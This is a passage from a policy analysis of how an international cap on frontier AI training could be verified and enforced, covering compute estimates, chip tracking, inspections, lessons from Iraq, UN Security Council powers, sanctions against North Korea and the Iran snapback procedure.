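Even if approval were instant, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations in the 24 hours before inspectors enter, a third of the draft's limit for new models. The owner would struggle to remove the chips in that time, because a standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and the whole cluster more than 160 tonnes. But the owner could send the model's weights over a network within minutes. Article X allows searches of people and vehicles but doesn't mention network traffic, so inspectors could prove that the hidden cluster existed and still miss the model.

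### What inspectors could check

Specialists disagree less about verification than they seem to. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need major investment in monitoring equipment. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the firm Gladstone AI, sounds much more pessimistic in his interview with Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He says the United States does not have the technology today to confirm with confidence that China has stopped.

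The two claims are compatible because the study describes what states could build, while Harris describes what they already have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* supports both. Most of the methods it reviews need years of research before they can be used, but inspectors with enough access to data centres can often make up for the missing technology. An agreement signed in an emergency would therefore have to rely on on-site inspectors at first.

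Roughly, the studies support these levels of confidence:

| Question | Main methods | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips still there? | Counting, cameras | High, given access |
| Does the state have hidden chips? | Sales records, satellites, electricity use, informants | Fair for large clusters, poor for small ones |
| Is a known cluster training a model? | Limits on data links, repeating declared work, secure add-on processors | Low to moderate today |
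| What is a finished model doing? | Monitoring its inputs and outputs | Unclear |
| Is anyone doing banned research? | Interviews, resident auditors, whistleblowers | Fair for large projects, poor for small teams |

To find hidden chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because a violator can spread its training across many ordinary buildings. Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the time the chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. An answer within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away by optical fibre. An owner could defeat this check by extracting the secret key that the chip uses to sign its answer and having another machine answer from somewhere else.

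Electricity use can reveal a large cluster but gives little indication of what the cluster is doing, since training a model and serving customers both keep the chips busy. According to the study, inspectors would probably find it hard to tell the two apart from power readings if a government were trying to deceive them.

Limits on data links look more promising. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. A full set of corrections for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes. Chips that serve customers mainly send out text, and 128 of them might produce less than a megabyte of it per second. If inspectors capped the outside connection of such a group at 10 megabytes per second, it could still serve its customers but would need almost 56 hours to send one set of corrections to another group. Training takes many thousands of such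 exchanges. A violator could compress the corrections and send them less often, so inspectors would have to tighten the cap as those methods improve.

Inspectors could also account for how a cluster's chip-hours were used. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors who can explain more than 90% of them have ruled out a forbidden run within that month. If the operator spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to explain more than 99% of that year's chip-hours. To test the operator's records, they could repeat a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. No such data centre exists, and the study calls this requirement a tall order.

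A proposal from October 2026 would rely more on the design of the chips themselves. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the proposal, describe in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* chips that can run existing models but lack operations needed to train new ones efficiently. Factories would make only these chips for about ten years. Members of the same group write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that states would phase out the older chips, which can both run and train models. Inspectors would still have to watch the older chips until then. The group concedes that training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect. To go well beyond OpenAI's Astra, however, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to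 pass them off as a commercial service throughout.

Research is the hardest activity to check because it needs little equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Under their draft, American and Chinese officials would interview such people, and states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The draft lets a researcher's own government sit in on the interview, which could easily frighten an honest witness into silence. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence services to notice a large secret project, but they accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might go undetected.

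Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly have published a two-part legal proposal on the forum Just Security. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If Martin and Kelly are right about the incentives, inspectors would spend more time reassuring two willing governments than catching a determined cheat, which is much harder. Audits suit the first task but work less well against a secret state project, because no auditors would be examining it. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification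 measures now.

### Missed weapons and a false accusation in Iraq

Iraq shows that inspectors and governments can miss a real violation or allege one that does not exist. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre and reported no problems. At the same time, Iraq was running a secret enrichment programme with thousands of staff, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Foreign intelligence services had underestimated the programme's scale, which is a reason to doubt that they would notice a large AI project. After this failure, the IAEA gained wider access to undeclared places through the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to sign.

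After the war, the Security Council sent inspectors with far greater powers, but Iraq still hid its biological weapons programme from them for four years. The inspectors found evidence of it in trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Its hospitals could have used only a small part of that. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive programme, but it admitted filling weapons with biological agents only after a senior official defected in August. An enforcer that tracked AI chips from the factory could likewise check whether a country can account for all the chips it bought.

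The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before an American and British bombing campaign, and came back in November 2002. In less than four months, the team responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles visited 411 sites and found no active weapons programme. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. Hans Blix, who led the other team, asked for months more. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. They and other Council members disagreed about whether earlier resolutions authorised war. The American-led search that followed found no stockpiles, only old, abandoned munitions.

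Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not prove that they were gone. It also kept obstructing inspectors for years. A developer accused of keeping a forbidden model could likewise be unable to prove that it had deleted the model, because nobody can yet verify that every copy is gone.

The American case also shows how weak evidence can look strong through repetition. Much of the claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted to lying. Suppose that one suspected site in a hundred hides a real violation, and that a source flags 90% of real violations but also 5% of innocent sites. When that source flags a site, the chance of a real violation is only

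0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 15%.

A second source with the same error rates raises this to 77% and a third to 98%, but only if the sources are independent. Two agencies that rely on the same informant count as one source.

The proof required should therefore rise with the severity of the response. A credible tip is enough for an inspection, which does little harm if the tip is wrong. Physical discovery of an undeclared cluster is enough for a finding of breach. A refusal to admit inspectors should also count as a breach and bring penalties, but Iraq's record is a good reason not to treat it as proof of what is inside. Before anyone uses force, they should have physical evidence, independent of the accuser's own intelligence, that the cluster is in use and large enough to produce the forbidden capability. The MIRI draft is much looser. It requires credible information for an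 inspection and credible evidence for military action, and the two articles don't define either phrase.

People who fear extinction from ASI may find this standard reckless. If missing a real project were 99 times worse than attacking an innocent site, minimising expected harm would favour attacking whenever the chance of guilt exceeded 1%. But a 1% rule would permit attacks on almost any large data centre with an uncooperative owner, and governments would have little reason to join an agreement that exposed them to such attacks. The largest runs also take long enough for inspectors to gather some evidence. A three-day run at the MIRI limit leaves almost no time for this, but at present it would produce a model less capable than many that already exist. As training methods improve, inspectors will have less time to confirm a suspicion before a dangerous model exists.

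## How the UN Security Council authorises enforcement

If a government refuses to shut down a hidden cluster on its territory, other states may normally use force there only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission, even if they have conclusive evidence of the cluster. The Charter of the United Nations, in force since October 1945, sets out how the Council gives that permission. The drafters had invasions in mind, but the Council has since extended the rules to cover civil wars, terrorism and an epidemic.

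### What the Charter allows

In principle, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, which would seem to include a training run in a country's own data centre, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

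Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures without deciding who is in the right. The Council could ask a government to halt a suspected training run and keep its computer logs while inspectors investigate. Lawyers disagree about whether such a call is binding, but the Council must take account of a refusal. Provisional measures would suit AI better than most of Chapter VII, because a forbidden run may last only days.

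Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations, and its list is open-ended. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by the independent organisation Security Council Report, notes that the article's phrase "other means of communication" gives some support for measures against digital networks. The Council could therefore probably order states to stop renting computing power to a violator or to cut its data centres' links abroad.

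Under Article 42 the Council may authorise force if it considers that measures short of force would be inadequate or have proved so. It doesn't have to try sanctions first. The article mentions only air, sea and land forces, so on a strict reading it would not cover a cyberattack that disabled a computing cluster. Security Council Report also describes a broader reading, based on the article's purpose, under which the Council could authorise cyber operations too. This reading avoids the odd result that the Council could approve bombing a data centre but not disabling it remotely.

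Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and the agreement of all five permanent members, though in practice an abstention by one of them doesn't block it. Any seven members can also defeat a proposal by withholding their votes. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. A permanent member accused of forbidden AI training could therefore veto measures against itself.

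Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts their Charter duties above those under any other treaty. Libya tested this in 1992, when Britain and the United States wanted it to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. On 3 March, Libya asked the International Court of Justice for protection under an aviation treaty that allowed it to try the suspects at home. On 31 March, before the Court had ruled, the Council ordered Libya to comply. The Court then declined to grant the protection because the Council's order appeared to prevail over the treaty. Similarly, a state could not cite a trade agreement to justify delivering chips to a country under a Council embargo.

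The obligations a resolution creates depend largely on its verb. States must do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but they usually have a choice when it "calls upon" or "urges" them to act. A resolution that "authorises" force permits states to use it but doesn't oblige any of them to.

### Why the Council has no forces of its own

The UN Charter was meant to give the Security Council troops on call. Under Article 43, every member undertakes to provide forces, assistance and facilities on terms it negotiates with the Council. Article 45 requires members to keep air units ready for urgent action. Article 47 creates a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, to direct these forces under the Council.

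The Military Staff Committee reported in April 1947 with 41 draft principles, of which its members agreed on 25. The United States proposed a force with about 20 army divisions, while the Soviet Union wanted about 12. The Soviet Union also insisted that each of the five permanent members contribute forces of the same size and type, which would have limited everyone to what the weakest could supply. The others preferred contributions of comparable value, so that one country could send ships and another infantry. The Soviet Union wanted troops to stay in their own countries until the Council called on them and to go home soon after an operation, whereas the Western powers wanted to be able to station them at bases abroad.

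These details mattered because each side feared that the other would gain a military advantage from the arrangement. In 1948 the committee told the Council that it could make no further progress. No state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement, and the committee still meets every two weeks, though it has almost nothing to do.

The Council cannot order any government to send soldiers, so it authorises willing states to act under their own commanders. The Charter does not describe this arrangement, although Article 48 allows some members to carry out decisions on behalf of all. After decades of practice, most lawyers accept it. But it leaves enforcement to whichever governments want to do it, and in an AI case these would quite likely include the violator's commercial and military rivals.

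### Korea, Kuwait and Libya

| | Korea, 1950 | Kuwait, 1990 | Libya, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 83 | 678 | 1973 |
| Votes for and against | 7–1 | 12–2 | 10–0 |
| Abstaining or not voting | Egypt, India; Soviet Union absent | China | Brazil, China, Germany, India, Russia |
| Purpose | Repel the attack and restore peace in the area | Enforce earlier resolutions and restore peace in the area | Protect civilians |
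| Express limit | None | No force before a deadline of 15 January 1991 | No foreign occupation force |
| End date | None | None | None |
| Time from the start of the crisis | 2 days | 119 days | 30 days |

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union could have vetoed a response, but it was boycotting the Council because the Chinese Nationalists still held China's seat after losing the civil war. On 27 June the Council recommended that members help South Korea, and in July it asked them to put their forces under American command. The Council could do little more about the war after the Soviet delegate returned on 1 August, and a permanent member is unlikely to repeat the mistake of giving up its veto by staying away.

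The response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 followed the Charter's sequence much more closely. The Council found a breach of the peace the same day and imposed sanctions four days later. In late August it let navies enforce them. On 29 November, in Resolution 678, it authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq withdrew by 15 January. The American-led coalition began bombing two days after the deadline.

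Those 47 days were a reasonable time for an army to withdraw. In the same time, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations at the speed assumed earlier, which is sixteen times the MIRI draft's limit on a new model. An ultimatum to an AI developer would therefore have to require an immediate halt to training and reserve the longer deadline for dismantling the hardware.

The Council adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces were closing in on the Libyan rebel city of Benghazi. The resolution authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and civilian areas, and imposed a no-fly zone. Air strikes began two days later, and NATO took over command at the end of the month. The Council can act fast when a threat is visible and no permanent member objects strongly enough to veto, but an undeclared data centre is a much less obvious emergency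 than tanks outside a city.

### How vague wording caused disputes

The Korean War showed the risk of authorising force for a broad purpose. By the end of September 1950, UN-backed forces had largely repelled North Korea's attack and pushed its army out of most of the South. But the Council's stated aims also included restoring peace "in the area". The United States and its allies crossed into the North with the General Assembly's support, China then entered the war, and the fighting lasted until 1953.

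The same phrase reappeared in Resolution 678, which authorised force against Iraq in 1990, and Britain relied on it in 2003. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, argued that the ceasefire terms of April 1991, in Resolution 687, had suspended this authority on condition that Iraq disarm, but had not ended it. In November 2002 the Council unanimously found Iraq in "material breach" of those terms and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Goldsmith argued that Iraq then failed to cooperate fully, so the 1990 authority revived. The United States made a similar argument.

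Most international lawyers rejected this argument. The Council had authorised the 1991 war to free Kuwait, which had now been free for twelve years. The ceasefire resolution left further steps to the Council, so states could not decide by themselves that Iraq's breach allowed them to resume the war. When the Council adopted the 2002 resolution, the American ambassador assured other members that it contained no "hidden triggers" for force. The United States, Britain and Spain later sought another resolution, but withdrew it when they lacked the votes and France threatened a veto. Goldsmith himself had privately advised on 7 March that a further resolution would be the safest legal course.

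The revival argument was weak, but the drafting of the resolutions made it possible. Resolution 678 set no end date, and the ceasefire resolution did not expressly cancel it. An AI mandate would be even more exposed to this problem because nobody can verify that a model has been deleted. If the Council authorised force until a state had deleted a forbidden model, a rival could claim ten years later that the authority still stood.

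In the Libyan case, states argued about how much force the protection of civilians justified. NATO struck command centres and Gaddafi's troops well away from Benghazi, and France dropped weapons to rebels. Russia and China accused the coalition of using a humanitarian mandate to overthrow a government. South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, also complained. The coalition's leaders replied that Gaddafi's forces would threaten civilians as long as he held power. The resolution didn't clearly exclude that view, since it ruled out occupation but not a change of government.

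A committee of the British parliament concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention to protect civilians in Libya had drifted into a policy of regime change. Russia had already cited what happened in Libya when it and China vetoed a resolution in October 2011 on the Syrian government's violence. A coalition that stretches an AI mandate could likewise make the next one impossible to obtain, even if its first operation succeeded.

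### Could AI development count as a threat to the peace?

The Council has wide legal discretion to decide what counts as a threat to the peace. The Charter doesn't define the term, and Security Council Report describes findings under Article 39 as political rather than strictly legal. No court routinely reviews whether a finding is correct. The Charter is also widely understood to be neutral about technology, because its rules on peace and security concern effects rather than particular weapons.

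The Council has already used this freedom for dangers that involve no armed attack. In September 2014, when Ebola had killed more than 2,500 people in West Africa, it called the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. But the resolution mainly called on states to send help and lift travel restrictions, and it imposed no sanctions. On COVID-19, the Council said only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace, a weaker phrase that echoes Chapter VI. It adopted that text 112 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the organisation, a much less serious dispute than their rivalry over AI.

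The case for an Article 39 finding would be stronger in some situations than in others. If a government let its AI agents shut down another country's power grid, the Council could treat the damage much like that of any other attack. A state that broke an AI treaty and expelled inspectors would resemble North Korea, which the Council sanctioned in 2006 after its nuclear test. The case would be much weaker if a company trained a larger model with its government's approval, broke no treaty and harmed nobody, yet supporters of a global cap most want to stop this kind of training.

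The Council may be legally able to act on a forecast, since a threat is by definition something that hasn't happened yet, but its members would have to agree on the forecast. Ebola had a known cause and a daily count of deaths, whereas experts still disagree about whether the next generation of AI could escape human control. A government that benefits from the technology can rely on the experts who are less worried. Security Council Report warns that the security effects of new technologies may become clear only after their large-scale use, when they are harder to contain. In 2024, Switzerland and other members tried to make the Council take account of scientific developments earlier, but they failed to obtain even regular analysis from the Secretary-General.

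*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a 2026 study from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, lists five gaps in how the Council deals with AI. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise, and it doesn't consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. It struggles to establish, through its mechanisms, who is responsible for harm involving AI. It has done little to work out what AI means for findings under Article 39. It also lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work.

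The Council's lack of expertise and the unclear meaning of Article 39 would make a cap especially hard to enforce. Fifteen diplomats would have to decide whether an unfamiliar computation threatened the world, relying mostly on evidence from rival intelligence services. The NYU Center on International Cooperation sees no consensus among the permanent members for a new Council body on AI. It therefore recommends regular briefings, better use of existing experts and clarification of how AI relates to Article 39. These steps are modest, but the Council could decide faster in an emergency if it had already discussed what evidence it would need.

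So far, Security Council members agree more on the general danger of AI than on what the Council should do about it. Before a debate in September 2025, Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found broad agreement that misused AI could threaten international peace and security. The same organisation's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) noted that members had differing views on the Council's own role. That December, four of the fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a non-binding joint statement on AI's benefits and risks, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

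AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Council for safeguards, but the American representative opposed any new global governance structure. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) see such warnings from company leaders as a reason for urgent international legal work on AI. States could do much of that work through treaties without a finding under Article 39. The Council would still need such a finding to bind a country that rejects the treaties.

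### General duties under Resolution 1540

The Council can also impose rules on every state before any particular state has done wrong. It did this for terrorist financing in 2001 and for weapons of mass destruction in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. In Resolution 1540, the 2004 measure, the Council unanimously declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to peace and security. The resolution requires every state to deny support to private actors who seek such weapons, pass laws against their activities, secure dangerous materials and control exports.

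A similar resolution on AI could require all states to register large clusters, license training above a threshold, track chip sales and punish evasion. It would apply to countries outside any AI treaty and give inspectors and customs officers a common set of national laws to work with. Those laws may be more useful in practice than a vote to authorise force.

Resolution 1540 did not restrict the permanent members' own arsenals. It defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation that acts without any state's lawful authority in the activities the resolution covers. An AI resolution with the same definition would cover a gang that trained a model in secret, but it would exempt OpenAI if the American government licensed its work. To cover licensed developers, the Council would have to restrict what governments may license, which would constrain the United States and China far more than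 Resolution 1540 constrained any nuclear power.

Resolution 1540 also drew complaints that fifteen states were making law for the world without negotiating a treaty. Its sponsors had to assure others that it did not authorise force against states that failed to comply. Compliance has been uneven, and several states had still not submitted their first report, due within six months, more than fifteen years later. Most governments would probably find it easier to write export rules for AI chips than to police biology laboratories, because few of them have large clusters, and the difficulty lies with those that do.

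### What an AI mandate would have to contain

Suppose the Council agreed to act against a country that had hidden 10,000 H100s and turned inspectors away. A usable resolution would need operative paragraphs, the numbered clauses with legal effect, along these lines:

1. **Finding.** The Council determines that the country's undeclared clusters and its refusal of inspection threaten international peace and security.
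2. **Prohibited activity.** The country must immediately stop any training run above 10^24 FLOP and switch off every undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.
3. **Who may act.** If the country has not complied within 72 hours, states that have notified the Secretary-General may act under a single named commander.
4. **Permitted means.** They may disconnect, disable or remove AI chips at sites listed in an annex, and use the force necessary for that purpose. They may not occupy territory or try to change the government.
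5. **Civilian services.** They must protect hospitals, water, emergency communications and other essential services that depend on those sites.
6. **Reporting.** They report to the Council every two weeks, and independent inspectors confirm which chips they have disabled.
7. **Expiry.** The authority ends after six months, or earlier if inspectors certify that the listed hardware is out of use. A later breach does not revive it.

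The Council would struggle to agree on the finding, though drafting it would be easy. It also has plenty of practice with notification, reports and command. Most of the problems specific to software would come from defining the prohibited activity, the permitted means and the protection of civilian services.

A fixed FLOP limit would become outdated during the mandate itself. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, the limit that gives the same protection after t years is

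F(t) = 10^24 / r^t.

If the limit fell threefold a year, it would be about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP after six months, and if it fell tenfold a year, about 3.2 × 10^23. The Council could ask experts to update the number, but its members would first have to trust them with a power that might turn lawful research into grounds for military action. It would be safer to define the breach mainly by undeclared hardware and keep the FLOP limit secondary. The text would also have to say which number format counts and whether computation used to copy an existing model's abilities counts towards the total. Otherwise a developer could split one project into several runs and claim that each was legal.

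The permitted means depend on location, but software can be moved. Kuwait had borders, so everyone could see whether Iraqi troops had left. If a developer copies the weights to a server in a third country during the 72 hours, the list of sites no longer covers the model. The Council could order every state, under Article 41, to seize and report copies on its own territory. Some copies would still go undiscovered, and it would be dishonest for the Council to promise to eliminate them all. It should not authorise force wherever a copy might be, because almost any data centre could then become a target.

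The coalition might also want the model for itself. Its soldiers and technicians would have access to the machines holding the weights, and some of their governments would be racing to build similar systems. The mandate could require the coalition to destroy the storage drives on site in front of inspectors from a country outside it, but someone could still have copied the weights first. Chips are much less of a problem because inspectors can count them as they leave the site.

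Warning an operator before shutting down its cluster helps protect civilian services but gives up surprise. A commercial cluster may serve a hospital while training a model, and its operator would need time to move the hospital's work elsewhere. The operator could use that time to move the model's weights too. Enforcers might reduce this conflict by immediately cutting the cluster's general internet connection while leaving a narrow, monitored link for essential customers. This would require the operator's help or months of technical preparation, neither of which the Council can create by vote.

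Whether a mandate has an end date determines whom a veto helps. An open-ended mandate continues until the Council votes to stop it, and a permanent member in the coalition can block that vote. If the mandate has an end date, the coalition needs a new vote to extend it, which any permanent member can veto. The Council has put end dates on many mandates, including recent ones for Haiti and Gaza. An end date makes an operation less secure, but states that fear another Iraq or Libya would probably not vote for a mandate without one.

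### The Baruch Plan and enforcement without a veto

Some advocates of an AI treaty would rather avoid the veto. The idea dates back to the Council's beginnings, when the American government tried to deal with nuclear weapons through an international authority whose punishments no country could veto. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* reports that South Korea's president Lee Jae Myung, speaking at the Council's debate on AI in September 2025, recalled that nuclear weapons had been the UN's central concern at its founding.

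Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines. It would license harmless uses and inspect everything else. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect itself or an ally. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

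Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counterproposal, under which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. Since only the United States had any bombs, each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

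The two sides disagreed about more than the veto. The Soviet Union expected American allies to dominate any majority vote, and it was unwilling to let foreigners run its mines and factories. It was also working hard on its own bomb, with help from spies inside the American project. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect because it needed Soviet consent, which was never given.

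Dean Acheson, who had overseen the earlier American report on which Baruch built, thought the clause on the veto was a mistake. He reasoned that punishing a great power for a serious violation would mean war, and that no voting rule would make other states more willing to fight one. He preferred a system that gave early warning, so that governments could respond as they saw fit. His objection also applies to an AI council without vetoes. Such a council could declare the United States or China in breach by a majority vote, but the majority would still have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

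The order of concessions would be somewhat easier to negotiate for AI than it was in 1946, because at least two countries have advanced models and neither would have to give up a monopoly. They could freeze large training runs on the same day and open their data centres in matching stages. Baruch's negotiators did not have this option. Their successors kept talking until 1949 without agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August that year.

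## Sanctions, chip embargoes and interdiction

Governments have several measures to try before force, although Acheson thought punishing a great power would mean war. Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, states should normally try trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before sabotage or attack. They may skip these steps in an emergency.

After a violation, Article XI lets the Executive Council call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, but each member decides whether to act. The Council needs consensus for these measures too, so the United States or China could block any against itself. Scher and colleagues suggest that the Council could pass its recommendations on to the UN, as the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for serious cases.

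### How UN sanctions work

When the Security Council imposes sanctions under Article 41, it usually sets up a committee of all fifteen members to run them. The committee keeps a list of sanctioned people and organisations, and adds a proposed name if no member objects within a set period, which is ten days in the committee on Al-Qaida and the Islamic State (United Nations, 2023). One objection blocks a listing, so even the elected members have a veto at this stage.

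Once the UN Security Council lists a party, every state must freeze that party's money and other assets, and often must also deny its members entry and refuse to sell them weapons. If the party were an AI company, banks, cloud providers and chip suppliers would have to drop it, and any servers it owned abroad could be frozen too. The freeze would also harm the company's customers. In 2022 the Council adopted a standing exemption from asset freezes for humanitarian aid, and it would probably need another for hospitals that depend on a listed company's models.

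Many committees also have a panel of experts, who investigate evasion and report what they find. The experts can recommend names, but they can't list anyone themselves.

Sanctions committees sometimes list the wrong people. People and organisations on the Al-Qaida and Islamic State list can appeal to an independent Ombudsperson, whose first 97 completed cases led to the removal of 63 people and 28 organisations. Those on other lists have to apply through the Focal Point, which had processed 113 requests by April 2023, with 17 people and 17 organisations removed. If a committee listed AI researchers based on intelligence reports, an independent reviewer would be valuable.

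The United Nations fact sheets cite a study that found targeted UN sanctions effective at changing the target's behaviour in 10% of cases and at constraining it in 28%. Both figures are low, but an AI cap would depend mainly on constraint, because a government that opposes the cap still can't train a large model without chips.

### The end of the North Korea panel

A permanent member that turns against sanctions it once supported can end the monitoring of them, as Russia did with North Korea. The Council created a panel of eight experts, appointed by the Secretary-General, to monitor those sanctions in 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. On 28 March 2024, thirteen Council members voted to extend the panel's mandate for another year, China abstained and Russia vetoed the extension (Associated Press, 2024). In a joint statement published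 by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the United Nations (2024), five governments accused Russia of trying to silence investigations into North Korea's violations and its own.

The panel closed on 30 April, but the sanctions stayed in force because, unlike the panel's mandate, they had no end date. Anyone drafting sanctions for an AI agreement should therefore give the investigators an open-ended mandate too.

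In October 2024 eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to take over the panel's work outside the UN. Its members are the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and five European countries. The team publishes reports that combine its members' intelligence with public information. Its members sent the first report to the Security Council in a letter (United Nations, 2025). Before releasing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (MSMT, 2026), the team warned 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond.

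That report covers North Koreans who work abroad and send their wages home, which UN resolutions prohibit. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* puts their number at 35,600 to 101,280, nearly all in China and Russia. It puts their 2025 earnings at $450 million to $800 million. At the prices in the MIRI draft, $450 million would buy over 14,000 H100s.

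The team can name Russian and Chinese violators, which Russia and China could stop the panel from doing in its published reports. But it cannot add anyone to the UN list or require a government to respond. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) expected neutral governments to ignore the team, but expected multinational companies to pay more attention because they fear losing access to Western banks. It also warned that the team's members might treat China leniently to protect their trade. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) found that some Council members considered the team less authoritative than a UN body. The UN's own committee on North Korea had no chair at the time.

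North Korea called the September report illegal, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026). The team's members keep acting on such findings through their own laws. In October they welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

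The North Korea team has to trace workers and cargo through countries that don't want to help. A similar team for AI could be more effective if it included the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because chip and equipment makers there have sales records for many of the goods it would be looking for.

### Snapback and Iran in 2025

The Council has once managed to turn the veto round. In July 2015, Resolution 2231 endorsed a deal under which Iran limited its nuclear programme and the UN lifted most of its sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. The resolution therefore contained a procedure known as snapback:

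1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance by Iran.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. The resolution needs the usual nine votes and no veto.
4. If it fails, the old sanctions return after the thirtieth day.

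Normally, one permanent member can prevent sanctions. Under snapback, one permanent member can prevent the Council from keeping them lifted.

Britain, France and Germany notified the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025 that they were triggering the return of UN sanctions on Iran. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against and two abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions' return by six months also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time.

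Russia and China declared the procedure invalid and refused to recognise the result. China's refusal matters because it buys most of Iran's oil exports. Both countries can also obstruct the committee meant to oversee the restored sanctions, because it works by consensus. Snapback made the sanctions legally binding again within a month, but it couldn't force Iran's main partners to apply them.

An earlier attempt failed because Security Council members disagreed about who could start the procedure. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members rejected this argument, and the Council's president took no further action.

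States could write snapback into an AI agreement, with some changes. Because there are no earlier AI sanctions to restore, as there were for Iran, the Council would have to adopt a full set when the agreement began and suspend them at once. It would also have to shorten the 30-day wait before sanctions return, preferably to three days, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days, ten times the MIRI limit.

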